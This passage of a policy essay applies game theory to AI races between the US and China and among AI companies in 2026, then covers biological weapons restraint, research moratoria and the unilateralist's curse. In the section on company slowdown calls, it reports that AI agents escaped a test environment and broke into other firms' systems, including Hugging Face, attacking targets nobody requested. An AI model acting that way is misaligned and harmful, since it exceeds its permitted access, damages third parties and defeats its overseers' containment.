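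The terms of an agreement also matter. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, warns that "arms control" could write existing technological gaps into international rules.

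The table above gives both countries 0 for mutual restraint. Suppose instead that a freeze at current positions were worth −4 to China. At a 12% risk of losing control, China would get −3.2 by racing alone, so it would rather race than accept the freeze. America would still prefer the freeze. A Chinese refusal would then show only that China disliked those terms. China might still accept other terms, such as a limit that let it catch up before both countries stopped.

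The payoff for winning the race may also be lower than supporters of racing assume, even if the winner's AI works perfectly. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate foreign countries would give whoever controlled it similar power at home. A fast, secret American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

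Sacks thinks that nobody could verify an agreement with China. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, and that the project would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. They say verification has worked under these conditions in the past. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that training the most advanced models may continue to need huge computing centres, which are relatively easy to monitor.

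They also expect better algorithms and chips to let developers do more with less hardware, so a limit on large computing centres would become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Sacks therefore has a stronger case against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years.

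RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, connects verification to domestic regulation. In their model, each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, the two states repeatedly choose to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped. Restraint can then fail even if both states want it, because each doubts that the other will make its industry visible.

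In the model, the fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since a cheat shares the danger it creates. It does not deter cheating done purely to get ahead, and preventing that requires detection and punishment. As in the model of Abraham and colleagues, punishment becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI approaches. Sytsma and Moon suggest preparing penalties and rewards that would still matter after AGI arrives.

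If they are right, American opposition to AI regulation weakens the country's bargaining position. Sacks objects that America could not check on China, but with little oversight at home, America could not prove its own restraint either. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that China already requires developers to register most public-facing models and put them through tests. Those rules mainly concern political content and social stability, and they might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

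### What the two governments have said and done

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. But in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that America rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported multilateral oversight, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this a reversal of the two countries' positions two years earlier.

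Both governments have since tightened control of AI. MacCarthy reports that by July 2026 the United States was using export controls to decide which of its companies' models the public could use. China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and had told users to remove Anthropic's models. Each government feared that the other would use its models for cyberattacks.

When American company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that regulation would help China overtake America. China did not embrace a slowdown either. Chan explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and think that AI that can rapidly improve itself is a long way off. Policymakers there seem to agree, and care more about spreading AI through the economy. They have little reason to slow down for a crisis they do not expect soon, and Chinese companies are trying to go faster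 to catch up. But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said that September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, according to the Associated Press.

After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met later in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In mid-October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove technology made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Global Times commentary criticized the order and said that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technology, but also proposed cooperation on reporting incidents and on testing AI agents that exceed their permissions.

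The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such commitment in the written statements.

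### Who is ahead

China trails the United States by much more in computing power than in the quality of its models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the causes of the gap apply across China. The country has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

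Chan nevertheless describes the models of DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies as nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Many American companies use Chinese models because developers can download and adapt them freely. It is therefore hard to say how close the race is. China is near enough to overtake if the best model decides the outcome, but America's lead may be large if the winner is whoever can run the most AI researchers on the most chips.

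### What their conduct reveals

Some American actions do not fit the belief that coming second in AI would be fatal. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of controls on chip exports, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the country's survival would hardly let companies sell its rival the means to catch up. Loosening the controls suggests that officials value the lead less than they say, or that commercial interests influence them more than the survival argument implies.

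There is also little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open. The restrictions MacCarthy describes have since weakened the point about open models. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it might start racing if it became convinced that America was.

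China's efforts to catch up do not show which game it is playing. A government that expected ordinary economic gains from AI, and no superintelligence for a long time, would push its companies to go faster whatever America did. It would be in something like a deadlock over commercial AI, but might still prefer mutual restraint if it believed superintelligence was near. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), call the whole competition a stag hunt, in which part of the prize is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the other side's threat. That may well describe crisis management but not the contest over chips.

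The agreements announced in September and November are weak evidence of how either country ranks restraint and racing. Two governments in a deadlock could still report accidents to each other and keep humans in charge of weapons, because neither measure requires them to slow down. An offer to limit computing power under inspection, on terms that did not keep China in second place, would provide much stronger evidence, because a government that preferred a mutual race would reject it even if it were certain that the other side would comply.

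## What AI companies did when their leaders called for a slowdown

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that the whole industry should slow down. Their conduct tests the race argument. If they were sincere and in a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep racing until someone could enforce a limit on all of them.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

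Some companies had already allowed for careless rivals in their safety policies. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment also must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

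In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy's commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. On this view, even a company that cared only about the world would rather join a race than hold back alone (P > S).

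The change was controversial. In a forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite pointed out that the old policy had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones, but acknowledged that the company had given people a different impression. A critic on LessWrong replied that Anthropic's employees had never, in conversation, described the commitment as conditional, and called making it so a massive change.

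The new policy still contains promises to slow down, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress. There are two cases:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
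- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless or merely secretive, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

We would expect a player in a stag hunt to make the second promise. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do better to race when its rivals were careful, so it would make such a promise only if it expected never to have to keep it. The condition is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four competitors and an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 66% chance of getting it about all four. If every company adopted the same policy, each could wait for the others' evidence and none would have to slow down.

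### From the June proposal to the September essay

On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But Quartz reported that the company did not offer to pause alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic wanted several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. It warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

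In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by 2 August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

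OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's company xAI was notably absent.

The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. It could equally be a stag hunt, since that pressure shows only that racing when everyone else races (P) is better than slowing down alone (S). The two games differ in what a company would do if its rivals had already slowed down, which the letter leaves open.

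*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He thought that no lab had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

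1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not limit its speed. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

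When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, his rivals replied within a day. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. None of the three committed his company to slowing down, although Altman had said the day before that OpenAI was considering it, preferably together with the rest of the industry.

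### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord has four layers of controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

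None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signers' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The July letter had described a different problem, in which a company that wants to be more careful would lose too much by doing so while others do not.

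The outside audits could help companies trust one another. But the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so rivals may learn little from one company's good result. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

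### Why not slow down alone?

Sceptics can reply that the companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading labs could, in theory, do so at any time. Altman said in September that it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Someone who believes the risk is anywhere near that high seems to have a strong reason to stop adding to it.

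The companies respond that one company slowing down alone would achieve little. Gan's model of three labs only partly supports this. The risk of catastrophe still falls somewhat when one lab holds back, and a lab that counted everyone's losses would consider even that reduction well worthwhile. To justify racing, such a lab would also have to believe that the others would become more dangerous without it at the front, as Anthropic's policy suggests. That may be true, but outsiders can hardly check it, and a company that wants to race anyway has a motive to believe it.

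Axios reported that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. A company whose models have just broken into other firms' systems has selfish reasons to stop and fix the fault, so the pause is weak evidence that it would slow down to reduce a shared hazard.

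If AI companies agreed to slow down together, they might violate antitrust law. The law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, because customers then pay more or wait longer for something better. Price competition is also a prisoner's dilemma among sellers, and the law keeps them in it for their customers' benefit. A pact to develop AI more slowly might be a cartel of this kind, or it might protect the public from a disaster, depending on whether the race does outsiders more harm than good.

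Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as describing a cartel, but it also fits a fair way out of a prisoner's dilemma, because any such solution leaves the players' relative positions roughly unchanged. If the companies let outsiders decide when the limits should end, that would be stronger evidence against a cartel.

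Amodei asked for antitrust exemptions in specific areas. Altman said that OpenAI did not need one before acting on safety, and he is surely right about measures that a company takes alone. Companies can also work on some common standards without new laws, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei urging them to do so. The legal doubt is mainly about a common limit on the speed of AI development, which is the agreement that would matter most.

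### Releases and training after the calls

The companies kept releasing new systems. OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous AI products on the day of the Accord. Anthropic's safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November, about six weeks after the company signed the Accord (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

However, releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI. A company can hold back a finished model while using it to build the next one, or release several products based on the same research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its underlying rate of progress has not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when we include its unreleased models.

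The best evidence about those models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic therefore kept training new models around the time of Amodei's essay, which his definition of pacing allows.

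METR's figure mostly covers the period before the essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterward. A high figure also would not prove by itself that the company had broken its word. If AI tools would have raised the pace to 2.5 times the old rate and Anthropic held it to 2.2, the company would have slowed down while still moving faster than before. To detect such restraint, evaluators would need to know what the company could have done, for example by tracking how much computing power it moved from capability research to safety.

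On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic's promises about competitors apply to models at this level, so the company may soon have to decide whether the conditions of those promises hold.

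That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the proposed law voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that the labs, wanting to protect their intellectual property, were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised.

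Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR still published an estimate of the speedup, which rivals deciding whether to hold back need more than the methods behind it.

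### How to tell a dilemma from a pretence

Leaders who call for a slowdown but keep racing may be in a prisoner's dilemma. They may instead be in a stag hunt without enough trust, or they may be insincere and prefer that everyone race, which would make the game a deadlock. The three explanations predict different behaviour only when circumstances change.

| Game | If rivals keep racing | If rivals have verifiably slowed down | If a law would slow everyone down |
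|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Support it |
| Stag hunt | Race | Slow down | Support it |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Oppose it |

The events of 2026 fall almost entirely in the first column, where all three predictions are the same, so much of the argument about sincerity doesn't help tell the games apart. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. We would expect the behavior Calvin listed in any of the three games if rivals were racing. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but not that it would hold back if its rivals did.

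Another suspicion is that the calls were marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, one of several readings Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, these two could gain from a general slowdown even if they cared nothing about safety, like the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model. Even sincere support for a slowdown could then be weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

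Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits is some evidence that Anthropic is not in a deadlock, but it is weak evidence while Trump opposes a slowdown, because a company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. Companies' lobbying on such a bill when it was close to a vote would be much stronger evidence either way.

One leading lab could test whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt by slowing down for a fixed period and extending the slowdown only if the others followed. Evaluators would publish comparable estimates of every lab's speed. The leading lab might lose little even if the others didn't respond, as happened to the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example. If the other labs kept racing despite good evidence that the first had slowed down, lack of trust would not be the main obstacle, and only enforcement could help the labs that wanted a general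 slowdown. If the others followed, they might be in a stag hunt, or they might be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and afraid of restarting the race. In either case, the labs could slow down without waiting for a law.

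## Biotechnology: weapons bans, research moratoria and the lone actor

With biological weapons, restraint means giving them up and racing means developing them. The United States gave them up in 1969, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, remained free to build them. According to the race argument, no great power will do this. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme.

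### The American renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he renounced all biological warfare, including the use of agents meant only to incapacitate, and confined research to defence. Nixon did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

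The same order kept American chemical weapons, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon faced the same rival in both cases, so the weapons themselves must explain the different decisions. Nixon (1969) warned publicly that biological weapons could have unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable consequences. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from biological weapons of its own, even if the Soviet Union had them.

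The United States preferred mutual restraint to arming alone (R > T) and restraining alone to a race by both (S > P), so restraint was its dominant strategy. The second premise of the race argument, that racing is better for each actor whatever the others do, was false for one of the two main actors.

Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such research from a weapons programme, and Jervis thought this kind of ambiguity made the security dilemma worse.

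### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted that any treaty cover chemical weapons too, but in March 1971 it offered a draft on biological weapons alone. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Nixon that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy America had already adopted on its own.

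Neither draft provided for inspections on the ground. Kissinger explained that effective inspections would have to be extremely intrusive, in America as well as in the Soviet Union. Since the weapons were of "questionable utility", American agencies were content with a procedure for complaints to the United Nations. The historian Milton Leitenberg later told Congress that the British draft had included on-site verification and that the two superpowers removed it (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Kissinger's memo, written during the negotiations, contradicts him and is probably more reliable.

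American officials made this argument more generally in a chemical weapons paper from the State Department's records for 1973–76. They thought the amount of verification a treaty needs should depend on how useful the weapon is and how the risks from a violation compare with the gains from an agreement. This is a sensible way to estimate what a country would lose if its rival cheated. But whether the rival will cheat depends on how useful the rival thinks the weapon is, and the Soviet leadership did not share the American view.

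### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

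The Soviet files on the decision remain closed. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) inferred the motives from interviews with former weapons scientists and studies of Soviet military planning.

Fear of the United States may have played a part. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that America was still developing biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

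If fear was the main motive, the Soviet Union may have been in a stag hunt, and proof that America had stopped might have persuaded it to stop too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the disinformation may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it did not affect the decision. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that America had given up its weapons. Even so, the Soviet programme continued for another two decades.

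The Soviet leaders would have had other motives even if they had trusted Nixon completely. Military planners could hope to surprise enemies who had no defence against weapons they did not know about. The Soviet Union also had a rivalry with China, which American restraint did nothing to reduce. The two countries had fought on their shared border in 1969, and many of the scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought the weapons were meant for use against China.

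Soviet biologists had a further reason to propose weapons work, which had little to do with any enemy. Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics, which left Soviet biology far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up. Former colleagues told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he cared little about weapons but knew that the military would pay. He is supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation.

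Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought, much as Nixon did, that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones. They lost the argument to a general who had run the programme since the 1950s and to scientists who wanted laboratories. The Soviet choice seems to have depended heavily on which officials and scientists the leadership listened to, whereas the race argument treats a country as a single decision-maker.

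The following payoffs fit this history reasonably well. As before, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | Soviet Union restrains | Soviet Union races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Only the Soviet payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, America shows restraint and the Soviet Union races, which is what happened. The Soviet payoffs are more speculative than the American ones, and the Soviet Union may instead have been in a deadlock, but the equilibrium would be the same.

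These payoffs also explain why America had so little leverage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating. But America could not credibly threaten to rebuild its biological weapons, because rebuilding them would have left it worse off. The treaty provided no other penalty, and without inspections there was little chance of catching a cheat.

Western governments learned the extent of the programme only when a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories to visits, but Russian negotiators stalled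 until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

The United States did not go back to making biological weapons after it learned that the Soviet Union was cheating. That response is better evidence about its payoffs than anything Nixon's officials wrote.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, while the Soviet military was beginning to apply genetic engineering to weapons, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to postpone some experiments with the same technology. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the group feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California,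 broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

Any laboratory that ignored the moratorium could have gained several months on its competitors, in a field where the first to publish gets most of the credit. But to get that credit it would have had to publish its results, which would have shown colleagues, editors and funders that it had broken the moratorium. A Soviet weapons laboratory, by contrast, could succeed only if its work stayed secret.

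It also helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, and that those that waited expected to resume soon. An escaped microbe would probably have infected the laboratory's own staff first, so a reckless scientist would have borne much of the danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, which gave them a financial reason to comply.

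The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. They could settle what precautions scientists should take in open research, but had no way to check what governments did in closed laboratories. The moratorium's success is therefore good evidence that scientific competitors can restrain themselves for a few months, but much weaker evidence that military rivals can.

### Gene-edited babies

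In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists had no binding moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had only declared that it would be irresponsible to do so until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

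He Jiankui stood to gain fame. His team wrote in an ethics statement, reported by Antonio Regalado in *MIT Technology Review*, that they hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field. The children and any descendants would bear most of the risk. Rival scientists would lose only the chance to be first, so the experiment did not endanger everyone in the race.

The informal rule failed because nobody enforced it in time. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans, and some advised against them, but none warned the public. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethics documents. As in 1974, a scientist who wanted credit for an experiment had to disclose it, but He expected to be admired for his, and the girls had already been born when he disclosed it.

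The reaction made a second attempt less attractive. Scientists in many countries condemned He Jiankui, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos too, the Russian health ministry said that doing so would be premature. If countries had been racing to produce edited babies, we would expect China to have protected He and Russia to have tried to catch up.

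Restraint may not last. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. It said it would not go ahead unless it could show that editing was safe. As investors become interested, a scientist who goes first may expect money as well as fame.

### The unilateralist's curse

He seems to have believed he was helping people, although ambition clearly influenced him. A harmful act can happen even when nobody involved is ambitious or selfish. If many well-meaning actors are each able to do something harmful, it will happen if just one of them wrongly thinks it will do good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

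One of their examples is the release of rabbits into the Australian countryside. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each actor wants to act only if the act would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, so each makes an estimate, with some random error. If the act is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of mistakenly judging it good, the probability that all N of them judge it correctly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one gets it wrong and goes ahead is therefore

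1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten actors and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

| Number of actors | If each has a 1% chance of error | If each has a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same report, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that someone acts would be close to 10%. Real groups usually fall between these two cases.

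Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, these actors all want the same thing and have nothing to gain at each other's expense. They would agree on what to do if they agreed on the facts, so evidence that settled the facts would solve the problem.

Other actors' restraint is an opportunity in a prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, but in the unilateralist's curse it is a reason for caution, because they may have judged the same act harmful. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each actor independently judges correctly 90% of the time. You think it is good. If one colleague thinks it is harmful, the odds are even again. If two do, it is 90% likely to be harmful.

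### Whether to defer to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their information and reasoning. This is not always possible, because they may not know who the others are or may be afraid to spread the information itself.

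An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to the others. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else would act, so it should decide as if all the others had judged against acting. The more actors there are, the higher its estimate of the act's value should be before it acts. In one example, the true value typically differs from zero by about 1 unit, and the actors' estimates are off by about as much. Each actor should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

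Finally, actors can leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote, even if they still disagree. If the ten actors in the earlier example voted and at least six had to be in favour, the chance of the harmful act going ahead would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Requiring only two to be in favour would lower it to 26%. Where a vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor try to predict how one would turn out.

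It is not obvious who should vote. A vote limited to those who can perform the act leaves out people who never learned how because they thought it dangerous, as well as everyone else the act would affect.

The main objection is that deferring to others can block good work. Suppose an act is beneficial, but so unusual that each of the ten actors has only a 30% chance of recognizing this. If any one of them can go ahead alone, there is a 97% chance that someone will. If they need a majority, the chance falls to 5%. Many scientific and social advances began with people whose contemporaries thought they were wrong.

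Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats their admission as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also suggest that past scholars were often too obedient for other reasons, so the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so they may need less of this correction.

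A rule that gives everyone a veto has the opposite fault. If ten reviewers must all approve a beneficial experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse.

The case for deferring is strongest when the act cannot be undone. Scientists who wrongly postpone an experiment can run it later, as they did after Asilomar, but nobody could get the rabbits back once they were released. When a regulator can withdraw a new drug, or others can test a theory, a society may do better to let those who expect good results go ahead.

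### Mirror life

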